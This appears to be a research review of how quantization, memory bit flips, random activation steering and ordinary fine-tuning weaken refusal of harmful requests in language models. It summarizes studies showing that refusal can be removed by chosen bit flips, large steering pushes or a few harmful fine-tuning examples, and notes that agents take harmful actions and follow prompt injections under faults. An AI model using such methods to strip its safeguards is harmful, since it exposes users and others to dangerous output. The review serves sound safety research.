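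Kaya made six random versions of each model's rounding error. Three shuffled the errors within small groups of weights, and three replaced them with bell-curve noise of the same size. On average, these versions changed compliance by only −1.1 points in Llama and +0.4 points in Qwen. Reversing the sign of the real error moved the estimated effect in the opposite direction, and halving or doubling it changed the effect roughly in proportion. Kaya concludes that the shifts depend on the specific rounding error and not just on its size.

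The same would probably be true of any random error. If refusal responds in proportion to a small change, reversing any fixed change will reverse its effect, and doubling the change will double the effect. An average effect near zero doesn't mean that each random version was harmless. In Llama, the six versions changed compliance by −7.3, −6.0, −1.0, +0.3, +0.8 and +6.5 points, a standard deviation of about 5. The real error changed it by −10.3 points, the largest effect of the seven, which would happen one time in seven if rounding were another random draw.

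So rounding may do more harm than noise in some models partly by luck. Researchers can average the effects of noise over many draws, but a rounding method produces only one error per model, and that error can push the model toward refusal or away from it. *Bits or permutations?* (2026), which measured accuracy instead of safety, illustrates how much single draws vary. In a model with 0.6 billion weights, 4-bit rounding reduced accuracy more than one random error of the same size and less than another. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, the rounded version scored 11.9 points higher than the one noisy version it was compared with. The paper notes that rounding sets 16% of the weights to exactly zero and suggests that rounding errors could be consistent across layers in a way that noise is not, but it does not test this.

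The results in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) are hard to explain by luck alone. Eleven of the quantized models in this audit used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. In seven of them, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while a measure of text quality held steady or improved. If rounding errors were equally likely to point either way, one might expect about as many models to refuse more as to refuse less.

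Part of the explanation may be that well-trained models already refuse nearly all plain harmful requests, so noise can hardly make them refuse more. Kaya found both increases and decreases in compliance on tests where the original models complied with 18% and 45% of requests, which left room to move in either direction.

AWQ and GPTQ may also concentrate their errors where they have little effect on ordinary text, because both use sample text to choose the rounded values. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) points out that quantization methods try to reproduce the original model's outputs, an objective that gives no signal to protect aligned behavior. If the sample text contains no harmful requests, errors that matter only for refusal do not affect this objective and can accumulate. Such errors would be neither random nor deliberately aimed at refusal, and they could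 produce the pattern Liu and colleagues saw in Llama 3, with more harm to refusal for less general damage.

The evidence for this is mixed. Kadadekar found that, across models, the neurons that respond most strongly to harmful requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this didn't distinguish the models that lost refusal from those that kept it. Kaya found that AWQ barely changed Llama 3.2 3B's compliance, whereas Kadadekar found that it lowered the same model's refusal rate on plain requests by 23 points. Both found that Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format that many people use on laptops, hardly changed refusal.

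A model's usual quality checks may miss these shifts. When Kaya applied only half of the rounding error to Llama 3.2 3B, the model's predictions on ordinary text barely changed, but its compliance rate on the disguised requests fell by 5.8 points. Refusal may not be the behavior that rounding affects most, since *Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports that in a quantized Qwen3 4B, a test of deception was more sensitive to rounding than a test of refusal.

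### Flat or fragile

Both Peng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found a flat region around the original weights, while Liu and colleagues found that compliance rose with every level of noise in Llama 3. These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, partly because the studies used different amounts of noise. Even the lowest level in the Llama 3 experiment reduced general accuracy by three points, so it was probably past the region in which Chen and colleagues saw no change.

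The studies also used different requests. Both studies that found a basin used AdvBench, a set of blunt requests such as one for a virus tutorial. The unmodified Llama 3 8B complied with only 0.4% of them when Peng and colleagues tested it with the safety instructions written for Llama 2. It complied with 10.7% of the HarmBench requests, which suggests that it only narrowly refused many others in that set.

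How much this matters is clear from *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), on reward models, which score answers so that developers can train chatbots on the scores. The paper treats rounding as noise added to the margin by which a model prefers one answer to another:

chance that the decision flips = Φ(−margin ÷ standard deviation of the noise)

A decision with a margin of one standard deviation flips 16% of the time, and one with a margin of five flips about three times in ten million. In 30 combinations of model and rounding method, at least 89% of the flips occurred where the margin was less than two standard deviations. If refusal behaves similarly, the same noise could change many of a model's answers to borderline requests while leaving its answers to blunt ones unchanged.

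Many individual answers can also change while the overall compliance rate stays nearly flat, because changes toward refusal and away from it partly cancel. Kaya found that even 8-bit rounding, which barely affects a model's predictions, changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of the prompts in the test that supplied the start of a reply. About as many answers changed toward refusal as away from it, so the overall rate hardly moved. Refusal is therefore a large target for noise when measured by single borderline answers, but a small one when measured by the average refusal of blunt requests.

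### Layers that are sensitive to noise

The weights that matter most to safety when deleted don't seem to be the ones most sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time and measured how much the model's loss on safety examples rose, then did the same with rounding. They combined the two measurements into a sensitivity score for each layer and compared it with SNIP and Wanda, the scores researchers use to find weights whose removal ends refusal.

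| Model | Top layers by SNIP | Top layers by Wanda | Top layers by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 13, 14, 15, 16 | 28, 29, 30, 31 | 12, 24, 29, 31 |
| Qwen2 7B | 17, 18, 19 | 25, 26, 27 | 11, 12, 19 |

Only three of the seven most sensitive layers appear on either of the other lists. SNIP and Wanda both favor large weights, but adding equally strong noise to every weight can also do harm through a small weight if the output is sensitive to it. Both scores therefore seem to predict damage from noise poorly, as SNIP did with damage from fine-tuning.

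The team tested the lists by giving Llama 3 a little extra training in only the chosen layers. After 4-bit rounding, compliance was 9.0% with the most sensitive layers trained, 11.3% with the SNIP layers and 13.7% with the Wanda layers. Under noise at level 2, it was 10.7% for all three. The choice of layers seems to matter for rounding, but this test showed no sign that it matters for noise.

### Training for a wider basin

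To make refusal more robust, Liu and colleagues gave Llama 3 extra training, with 100 steps of ordinary safety training followed by 10 steps of zeroth-order optimization. At each of those 10 steps, they measured the loss a short distance away in a random direction and the same distance in the opposite direction, then moved the weights toward the side with the lower loss. Because the method compares losses at nearby weights, it should favor weights that stay safe when changed slightly.

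| Change to the weights | Original model | After safety training | After 10 further steps, all layers | After 10 further steps, sensitive layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit rounding | 21.0% | 9.0% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| Noise, level 2 | 16.7% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 10.7% |

Most of the drop in compliance with harmful requests, as scored by HarmBench's judge, came from the ordinary safety training. After that training, rounding the weights raised the compliance rate by only 2.3 points, down from 10.3. Noise still raised it by 5.3 points, compared with 6.0 before, so the training mainly lowered compliance in the model without noise and did not widen the basin much. The 10 further steps changed compliance by at most 2.3 points, or about seven requests.

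Chen and colleagues widened a basin much more by adding noise throughout a model's initial training. At each step, their method adds fresh noise to the weights, calculates the slope of the loss for the noisy copy, and uses that slope to update the original. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 127 million weights this way with noise of 0.01, and compared it with a normally trained one. With no noise added after training, the two models had almost the same loss on ordinary text, 3.11 and 3.05. With noise of 0.035 added to every weight, the normal model's loss rose to 7.41, while the noise-trained model's rose only to 3.52.

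This experiment shows that a basin for predicting text can grow, but it doesn't show the same for refusal, because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and has no safety training. The method may also be hard to apply to a finished model. In an earlier version of their paper, Chen and colleagues reported that when they used it only for fine-tuning, the basin widened but the model lost much of the ability it had gained in its initial training.

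## Accidental bit errors in stored weights

Added noise and rounding change nearly every weight in a model, while a memory error usually changes only one. This makes a memory error the closest analogue in a neural network to a point mutation in DNA. Computers store each weight as a row of bits, each 0 or 1, and a stray particle, a voltage fluctuation or an aging chip can flip one of them. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) put the typical error rate of data-center memory at 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ per bit in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has 128 billion bits, so at those rates it would have about one flipped bit or none.

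Data-center memory usually includes check bits that let the hardware repair a single flipped bit, but not larger errors. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's count of 72 interruptions from these larger errors during 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, an average of one every 18 hours. The hardware detected those errors and the job stopped. When an error goes undetected, the job continues with a slightly different model.

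### One flipped bit in a 16-bit number

Many language models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and seven for a fraction:

weight = ± 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

A weight of 0.0234375, for example, is 2⁻⁶ × 1.5, so its exponent is 121 and its fraction is 0.5. In binary, 121 is 01111001, where the digits are worth 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The table shows what happens to this weight when one bit flips.

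| Flipped bit | New weight | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.0236 | 0.5% larger |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.0156 | a third smaller |
| Sign | −0.0234 | reversed |
| Exponent bit worth 4 | 0.375 | 16 times as large |
| Exponent bit worth 64 | about 10⁻²¹ | effectively zero |
| Exponent bit worth 128 | about 8 × 10³⁶ | about 3 × 10³⁸ times as large |

Most weights are between 0.00003 and 2 in size. Only a flip of the highest exponent bit can push such a weight to 2 or above. The other 15 flips either change the weight slightly or bring it close to zero, and setting one weight to zero almost never matters. So about one random flip in 16 produces a very large weight.

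Another common format, float16, has a five-bit exponent, so the worst flip multiplies a weight by 65,536, which would turn 0.0234375 into 1,536. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) reports that models recover from errors better in float16 than in bfloat16, and better still when their weights are integers.

### Many harmless errors and a few that break the model

In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested OPT-125M, a small model from Meta with 125 million weights, after converting its main weight matrices to 8-bit integers. In each of 500 trials, they flipped each bit in those matrices with a probability of 0.0003, then measured perplexity. Perplexity stayed near normal in most trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst.

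Each trial was far harsher than a single mutation, flipping about 200,000 of the roughly 680 million bits in the matrices. Nearly all of those flips must have been harmless. Liu and Chen then replayed the flips from some of the failed runs one at a time and found bits that could wreck the model on their own.

If every failure had a cause of this kind, about 180 critical bits, or one bit in nearly 4 million, would account for the 5.2% failure rate. Sampling error alone allows a range of about 120 to 260. Liu and Chen traced only a few of the failures, so some may have needed several flips together, which would make the true number lower. Geneticists make the same kind of estimate from canavanine-resistant yeast, but this one is for the breakdown of the whole model.

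A flip can change an 8-bit integer by only a limited amount, so these bits must be critical because of where they are. All the critical bits that Liu and Chen traced belonged to weights that multiply the same element of an activation. That element reached about 6, while neighboring elements mostly stayed within 0.2 of zero. The error in a layer's output is the error in the weight times the element it multiplies, so a flip in one of these weights causes about 30 times as much output error as the same flip in a weight that multiplies a neighboring element.

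In 16-bit models, the position of the bit within the number matters more. Ko and colleagues flipped only the highest exponent bit of weights in Llama 3.2 1B, with an average of about 1.5 flips per trial. In 10 of 100 trials, the model's accuracy on four-choice science questions fell to nearly the 25% expected from guessing. With a tenth as many flips, accuracy collapsed in one trial out of 100. Both results imply that a single flip of this bit has about a 7% chance of breaking the model. Flips in the sign and fraction bits had no significant effect until the error rate reached 10⁻⁵, or about 1.6 million flips per trial.

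However, Ko and colleagues spread their flips over both weights and activations, and a run involved about 156 billion activation values but only about a billion weights, so only about one of the roughly 150 flips in those 100 trials would have landed in a stored weight. The experiment is good evidence about which bits are dangerous, but very weak evidence about how often a damaged weight breaks a model.

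Huang, Di and Li flipped one float16 bit per trial, in either a weight or an activation, in three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights. They measured accuracy on 13 tests of reasoning, languages, mathematics and coding. Flipping a bit in a weight before the model read the question lowered average accuracy across the three models by 0.5 to 4.2 points, depending on the test, with a mean of 1.5.

The small average loss seems more likely to come from a few very harmful flips than from slight harm by every flip. When the researchers flipped activation bits one position at a time, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini answered 63% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly after a flip in the highest exponent bit, and between 80% and 93% after a flip anywhere else. The unmodified model scored 84%, so these figures are noisy. Two flips in the same weight lowered Phi's average over all 13 tests by 3.6 points,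 compared with 1.6 for one flip. We would expect roughly this result if the second flip is another chance to hit a dangerous bit.

On science questions, the location of the error made a small difference to Phi's accuracy, which was 81% to 82% when the error was in any of the first 29 layers and slightly over 80% when it was in one of the last three. The team's explanation is that later layers can dilute an early error, while an error near the end affects the answer almost directly.

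An error in a weight also lasts longer than one in an activation, because the model reuses the weight for every token. On one set of coding problems, average accuracy fell from 42.4% to 38.2% after an error in a weight and to 40.2% after an error in an activation.

Some of a model's weights may also be idle. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many blocks of weights. In one such model, a flipped weight lowered accuracy on science questions by 0.7 points, half as much as in its ordinary counterpart, probably because many of the flips hit blocks not in use.

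Each bit error in hardware outside the stored weights also seems to have an independent chance of causing a failure. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the registers where a graphics chip holds numbers during a calculation. Averaged over six models, one flip crashed the program or changed its output in 21.7% of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6%, close to the 85.9% expected if each flip acted independently. Many of these failures were crashes caused by corrupted memory addresses, so the percentages themselves don't apply to stored weights.

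### Refusal and alignment under random errors

These experiments measured accuracy, perplexity or whether the output changed, but none measured refusal. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) lists what representative studies of hardware errors in language models have measured. The only listed study concerned with harmful requests examined deliberately chosen bit flips.

Tests of general ability are a poor substitute for tests of refusal, because a model can lose refusal only if it still works well enough to answer. Wen and colleagues found that low error rates mostly produced fluent answers with faulty logic, while high rates produced strings of meaningless tokens. On coding problems, the output was entirely meaningless once the rate passed 10⁻⁹, or about 128 flips in a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights. Any loss of refusal would therefore have to come from few enough flips that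 the model can still give coherent answers.

The most direct evidence comes from simulations in *FATCAT* (2026) that briefly overwrote 16 bytes at a random place in the weights with random data. In a 16-bit model, this alters eight neighboring weights, a much harsher error than a single bit flip. Of 100 errors sampled per model, 3% in Llama 3.2 1B and 13% to 14% in Gemma 3 1B added at least ten unsafe answers per 100 harmful requests. Errors turned nearly all of the output into garbage in 16.9% of cases in Llama and 5.2% in Gemma.

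In Llama, a random error was about five times as likely to wreck the model as to make it noticeably less safe. In Gemma, it was more than twice as likely to make the model less safe as to wreck it. The samples are small (the true share for Llama could be anywhere from 1% to 9%), but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the models. The difference is consistent with the noise experiments, where refusal failed before general knowledge in some models but not in others.

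Some forms of quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits, greatly reduced the risk. With four 8-bit and 4-bit formats, none of the 200 errors sampled per model and format had this effect, so the true share is probably below about 1.5% for each combination. Quantization weakens refusal in some models, but it can also protect refusal from memory errors because it limits how large a damaged weight can become.

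Other alignment-related behavior shows no consistent shift. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 27 to 30 billion weights as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. They compared over 2,400 normal runs with over 4,300 in which they flipped two bits in one random weight. They chose two flips because ordinary error correction would repair a single flip.

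One test used scenarios in which an agent might take a harmful action. Qwen3.6-27B did so in 33.3% of normal runs and 42.2% of faulty ones, but the share fell from 5.6% to 3.4% in Qwen3.8-27B and from 5.6% to 4.5% in IBM's Granite 4.1. The percentages fit a sample of about 90 faulty runs per model. Even if there were as many normal runs, the rise in Qwen3.6 would amount to eight runs, which could easily be chance.

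Another test measured the success rate of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that an agent reads while working. Among pairs of runs in which the agent completed its task both with and without the bit error, that rate changed by at most 1.6 percentage points in any model.

Individual errors can still have large effects even when the average is this stable. Rubey and colleagues took one random error that had caused a prompt injection to succeed and ran the damaged Qwen3.6 on the whole set of tasks. The attack's success rate rose from 31% to 43%, and in tasks set in the messaging program Slack it rose from 57% to 92%. The model completed 58% of its tasks, compared with 56% before the error. Errors like this matter most for safety because ordinary performance checks would miss them. But the team picked this error because it had already done harm, so the result shows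 that such errors exist, not how common they are.

### What a chosen set of bits leaves unknown

*PrisonBreak* (2024) reports that changing at most 25 deliberately chosen bits can remove refusal from open models. Finding one set of bits that works doesn't show how many other sets exist, and the same is true of the critical weights that Wei and colleagues deleted.

A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, and there are about 10²⁵¹ possible sets of 25 bits. If flipping the bits in only one of those sets removed refusal, 25 random flips would essentially never remove it. If 10²⁵⁰ of the sets had that effect, 25 random flips would remove refusal about one time in ten.

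Estimates from repeated searches would tend to undercount the bits that can disrupt the behavior when flipped. Researchers could run many searches and count how often the same bits come back, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. But a search for the most effective bits tends to return to the ones that are easiest to find, so the same bits could keep recurring even if many others existed.

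Random trials avoid this bias, so 26 failures in 500 runs can support an estimate of 180 critical bits in OPT-125M. Nobody has published a comparable count for refusal. Getting one would require a safety-trained model, many more trials than the 100 or 200 per format in *FATCAT*, and a test of ordinary ability alongside each test of refusal.

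## Pushing activations in a random direction

Adding a fixed list of numbers to a layer's activations is equivalent to changing a few thousand weights, far more than a memory error changes but far fewer than noise or rounding does. Researchers use this technique, called activation steering, to make a model more honest or more cheerful, for example. They also steer in random directions as a control, which gives another way to measure how large a target refusal is. Random pushes make some chat models carry out about 4% of the harmful requests they would normally refuse, with little loss of general knowledge. If refusal depends on one direction among thousands, a random push should almost always miss it, so even this rate is higher than expected.

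### A fixed push as a change to the weights

Many layers in a neural network multiply their input *x* by a weight matrix *W* and then add a list of learned numbers *b*, called the bias, which is the same for every input. Steering adds a vector *v*, multiplied by a strength α, to the result:

(*Wx* + *b*) + α*v* = *Wx* + (*b* + α*v*)

Adding a fixed vector to a layer's output is the same as changing the layer's bias, so a fixed push is equivalent to a weight change. Llama models leave out the bias, which is the same as setting it to zero, so steering one of them gives a single layer a nonzero bias. In Llama 3.1 8B, that bias would have 4,096 numbers, or about 0.00005% of the model's parameter count.

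Pushing activations is exactly equivalent to changing a bias only if the push applies to every token. The largest experiment with random pushes left out special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text, because the model wrote more coherently when they were skipped. Its pushes therefore closely resemble a change of bias but are not identical to one.

### What random pushes do to refusal

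In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Falcon families. For their main results, they added 1,000 random vectors, one at a time, to the activations at one layer, both while the model processed the request and while it generated the reply. They scaled each vector to a multiple of the average length of the activations at that layer. They tested the models on JailbreakBench, a standard set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories, such as fraud and malware.

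Another model, Qwen3-8B, judged the replies, with instructions to count incoherent or repetitive text as safe so that gibberish would not inflate the compliance rate. Human reviewers checked 100 replies that the judge had called harmful and agreed on 94. They did not check replies that the judge had called safe, so the true compliance rate could be higher.

The main result of *The Rogue Scalpel* changed between versions. The first version, from September 2025, reports that random pushes raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%. The abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, gives 1% to 13%. The table compares the main tests.

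| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Layer pushed | One third of the way through | Middle |
| Length of push ÷ average activation length | 2.0 (Llama), 1.5 (Qwen) | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| Average compliance, Llama | 17% (Llama 3 8B) | 4.6% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Average compliance, Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 3.8% |
| Compliance in the worst category | 27% | 13% |

The top of each range comes from the worst category of request, so the averages better reflect the typical effect. The shorter push probably explains most of the fall, although the layer and the Llama model changed too. In the first version, the pushes were longer than the activations. The revised pushes are still large, but they lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, by less than 1%.

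The team also pushed activations along directions taken from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. In the paper's first version, these pushes raised compliance by 2 to 4 percentage points more than random pushes did, and one of the most harmful features represented "brand identity". The revised abstract describes the two kinds of push as comparable. The danger therefore seems to come from large pushes in general, whatever concept they represent.

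Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* that random pushes led to much higher compliance. They rescaled each push to be about as long as the activation it was added to, applied it while the model wrote its reply, and repeated the test at every layer with 100 requests from AdvBench. At the most vulnerable layer, the push made Llama 3.1 8B carry out 41% of the requests and Qwen2.5 7B 45%.

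These figures are for the worst layer out of 32 in Llama and 28 in Qwen, whereas Korznikov's team averaged over 1,000 vectors at one layer. Gu and colleagues also report that 96% of the requests succeeded in Llama at one layer or more. An average compliance rate of only about 10% per layer would produce a figure that high if the layers failed independently, since 1 − 0.9³² is about 97%.

The same experiment also tested pushes of similar length aimed at harmful answers, using the slope of the loss to choose the direction. These raised compliance at the most vulnerable layer to 82% in Llama and 74% in Qwen, which made them only about twice as effective as random pushes. The gap between random and chosen changes of equal length was far wider for changes to the weights. One reason may be that a push as long as the activation itself already breaks many refusals in almost any direction, so choosing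 the direction adds less.

### Whether the refusal direction explains the effect

In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector's overlap with the refusal direction follows a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. The average size of the overlap, ignoring its sign, is about 0.8 standard deviations, or about 0.012. A random vector is equally likely to point slightly toward refusal or slightly away from it.

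Even an overlap of 0.012 can matter, because the overlap is multiplied by the length of the push. A push 0.75 times as long as the activation moves the activation along the refusal direction by about 0.9% of its length, on average. An activation spread evenly over all 4,096 directions would have only about 1.6% of its length along each. The push can therefore change the refusal signal by a large fraction of its normal size, especially if that signal is as faint as Reblitz-Richardson found it to be in OLMo-3. Korznikov and colleagues also found that their sparse autoencoder features had almost no overlap with the refusal direction, but they did not check the random vectors.

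The size of the overlap therefore doesn't rule out the one-direction account, but the pattern of failures is more informative. If only the refusal direction mattered, the half of the random vectors that point toward refusal should cause no failures. In the first version of the experiment, 830 of the 1,000 vectors made Llama 3 8B carry out at least five of the 100 requests, and 706 made Qwen2.5 7B do so. Both counts are well above half, so something else must have contributed to the failures, at least with pushes that long. In the revised version the count was 387, which the one-direction account could explain.

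If a model refused whenever a single score exceeded a threshold, a vector strong enough to break a firmly refused request would also break every less firmly refused one. Korznikov and colleagues found little sign of this. In the first version, a random vector that broke a request in one category was barely more likely than average to break a request in another. The sparse autoencoder features that broke requests in the most resistant categories were only slightly more likely to break easier ones.

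However, the failures can't be entirely separate. Llama's average of 17% corresponds to 17 broken requests per vector. If every vector were equally harmful and the requests failed independently, almost none of the 1,000 vectors would have broken fewer than five requests, but 170 did. The same calculation for Qwen gives about 24 such vectors, but there were 294. So some random directions are much more harmful than others, which we would expect if the requests partly share a mechanism but each also depends on its own directions.

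### Steering vectors that overlap with refusal

More direct evidence about the refusal direction comes from vectors built for other purposes. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, made vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness. Each vector was the average difference between a model's activations for answers that show the trait and answers that don't. The researchers used the vectors to steer six models with 3 to 32 billion weights and measured the change in compliance with harmful requests, sometimes adding a simple instruction meant to weaken refusal. Depending on the trait, compliance rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50.

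When the test included an instruction about how to begin the reply, overlap with the refusal direction predicted these changes well in five of the six models. Vectors that pointed away from refusal raised compliance, and those that pointed toward it lowered compliance. In those five models, overlap accounted for 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors, though the published statistics imply only about nine vectors per model. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, it accounted for 2%.

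The team then subtracted the refusal component from each vector and steered again. The effect on compliance shrank by 15% to 25%, on average, in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest, so the component explains only part of the effect. A strong correlation alongside a weak causal effect suggests that the vectors pointing away from the measured refusal direction also point away from other directions that affect compliance.

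Li, Fastowski and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. Refusal may depend on several directions, as in the cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found, so subtracting one leaves the others. Later layers may also recreate the refusal component, so a push that doesn't overlap with refusal at the layer where it is added can overlap with it a few layers later.

Both explanations also apply to random vectors. If a hundred independent directions affected refusal, a random vector would overlap with them as a group ten times as much as with one. Later layers could add to the vector's effect. In Llama 3 8B, Korznikov's team found that random pushes did the most harm at layer 15 of 32 and much less in the late layers, where few layers remain to transform the push. Late pushes may also be weak because earlier layers have largely determined whether the model refuses.

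Subtracting the refusal component from the random vectors and counting the failures again would be a better test than correlation or overlap. The result for trait vectors suggests that most of the effect would remain, but trait vectors come from differences between real activations, and random vectors lack that structure.

### Sensitive directions and general disruption

Some directions affect a model's output far more than others. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured this in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. For each direction, they estimated the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the push grows. They defined the loss by the probability of a word that typically opens the desired reply, such as "I" for a refusal. Across 36 combinations of model, behavior and layer, the largest curvature they found was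 50 to 3,727 times the smallest. They attribute the difference to later layers, which amplify changes along some directions and barely respond to others.

Because of this sensitivity, a small component of a push can have a large effect. The 15 most sensitive directions held only 1% to 5% of the squared length of ordinary steering vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the component in these directions, which held 2.6% of the squared length, made the steered model's word probabilities three to four times closer to those of the unsteered model. A random vector has only about 0.4% of its squared length in these directions on average, because they are 15 of 4,096 dimensions.

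If sensitive directions caused the failures of refusal, pushing activations along them should produce harmful answers. Azizi and colleagues took vectors meant to strengthen refusal, kept only the part in the sensitive directions, and pushed activations the opposite way. Llama refused all 100 harmful requests. Qwen2.5 7B fully complied with 1 of 50 requests, the same rate as without a push, and gave partial, incoherent answers to another 20. Pushing in the original direction made both models refuse or only partly answer nearly all of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

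These directions seem to disrupt the model's writing without making it comply. They probably don't explain most of the compliance that Korznikov's team found, because the team's judge counted incoherent replies as safe. They may instead limit the measured harm, since a push that scrambles the reply also prevents a usable answer. In the first version of the experiment, compliance stopped rising and then fell as the pushes grew larger and the text became less coherent.

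General disruption to the model is a poor explanation, at least for the revised pushes, which barely affected accuracy on MMLU. MMLU only tests choosing between four answers, so it could miss damage to longer writing, but the harmful replies were coherent enough for the judge to count them. The most plausible explanation is therefore that many directions affect refusal, that different directions matter for different requests, and that the refusal direction is an important one among them.

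### How far this counts against a small target

The results suggest that a random change can weaken refusal without doing similar damage to general ability. After a random change equivalent to setting 4,096 weights, Llama 3.1 8B answered 4.6% of the harmful requests it had previously refused and lost almost none of its general knowledge. Anyone who steers a model toward a harmless trait makes this kind of change, usually without checking whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

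They conflict less with the evidence for a safety basin, because the pushes are large. Weight noise with an α of 0.1 typically changes a matrix's output by about a tenth of its length or less, whereas the revised pushes change a layer's whole activation by half to three-quarters of its length. The comparison is rough, since noise enters at every layer and can build up, but the pushes probably move the model much further than the small weight noise that leaves refusal intact. A random push also acts in the same direction on nearly every token, so its effects are less likely to cancel out.

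How rare harm is depends on the cutoff used to define it, as with mutations that slow yeast growth. In the revised experiment, 39% of random vectors broke at least five of the 100 refusals, which is a large target. Vectors that break most refusals are much rarer. Even with the longer pushes of the first version, the most harmful of 1,000 sparse autoencoder features broke 49.

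## Ordinary fine-tuning as a change that is neither random nor aimed

Most changes to a released model's behavior come from fine-tuning on new examples, such as medical questions or a company's customer service records. Each step of fine-tuning follows the slope of the loss on those examples, so the change to the weights isn't random. It usually isn't aimed at safety either, since the developers only want the model to learn a task. But it can weaken refusal more than random changes of the same size do, especially when the new examples differ from the model's earlier training examples.

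### Refusal lost by accident

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model then used in ChatGPT, on harmless data. Two of their datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, contain general instructions with answers. A third, LLaVA-Instruct, contains conversations about images. After one pass through a dataset, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies that scored 5.

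| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama 2 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions. The rise from 5.5% to 31.8% occurred in GPT-3.5 Turbo, though some later papers attribute it to Llama 2. Llama 2's rates are far below the 94% it reached in the experiment on freezing safety weights, perhaps partly because that experiment counted any reply without a refusal phrase as compliance.

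Refusal weakened in all five cases, and larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally weakened it more. Mixing 250 safety examples into Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%, but mixing in 1,000 did not lower it further.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples raises the rate much faster. After five passes through ten harmful requests with harmful answers, the rate was 88.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 50.0% in Llama 2. For Llama 2, this took only five updates to the weights.

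### Equal distances in different directions

Those five updates must have been small. The team used AdamW, a standard training algorithm that divides each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent size, so one update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. The learning rate was 0.00005, so no weight could have moved by much more than 0.00025 in total, about 1% of a typical weight of 0.02. By comparison, Llama 2 7B still refused to write a virus tutorial after noise along one random direction had changed a typical weight by 25%.

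For Alpaca, the same calculation gives only a loose upper bound. One pass through its 52,000 examples takes about 400 steps, which could move a weight by up to 0.008, but many of those steps cancel out. A fair comparison needs the actual direction of the change, which Chen and colleagues measured in Qwen2.5 7B. They subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, rescaled the difference to the length of their random noise, and tested the model at points along that direction.

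The result depended on the training data. Chen's team treats the developers' long-context version of the model as trained on data similar to the original model's. For that version, the line looked much like a random direction, and refusal survived within the usual basin. For a model trained on Alpaca, the basin was narrower, with steeper sides. After ten steps of training on harmful requests from AdvBench, refusal collapsed quickly along the line, while general knowledge, mathematics and coding held up about as well as they do under random noise.

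This is the most direct evidence that ordinary training can be more dangerous than noise of equal size, but it comes from one model and one training run of each kind. The harmful training also used the same collection of requests as the safety test, which could exaggerate the collapse, though Qi and colleagues kept their training and test requests separate and still saw refusal fail. Even in a narrow basin, refusal survives if training stops well inside it, so the basin's width alone doesn't determine how often real fine-tuning breaks refusal.

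Chen and colleagues also argue that resistance to random noise should limit the damage from harmless fine-tuning, because training, unlike noise, is meant to improve a model. Their Alpaca result counts against this, since a change in the Alpaca direction did more harm than noise of the same length. But when they fine-tuned two small GPT-2 models on Alpaca, the one they had trained to withstand noise lost less ability than the one trained normally. A wider basin therefore seems to reduce the damage from fine-tuning.

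Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *AsFT* that in Llama 2 7B, too, refusal's tolerance for weight changes depends strongly on their direction. They defined an alignment direction by subtracting the base model's weights from the chat model's. Refusal survived much larger movements along this direction than along the direction in which harmful training moved the weights. They concluded that changes perpendicular to the alignment direction are dangerous.

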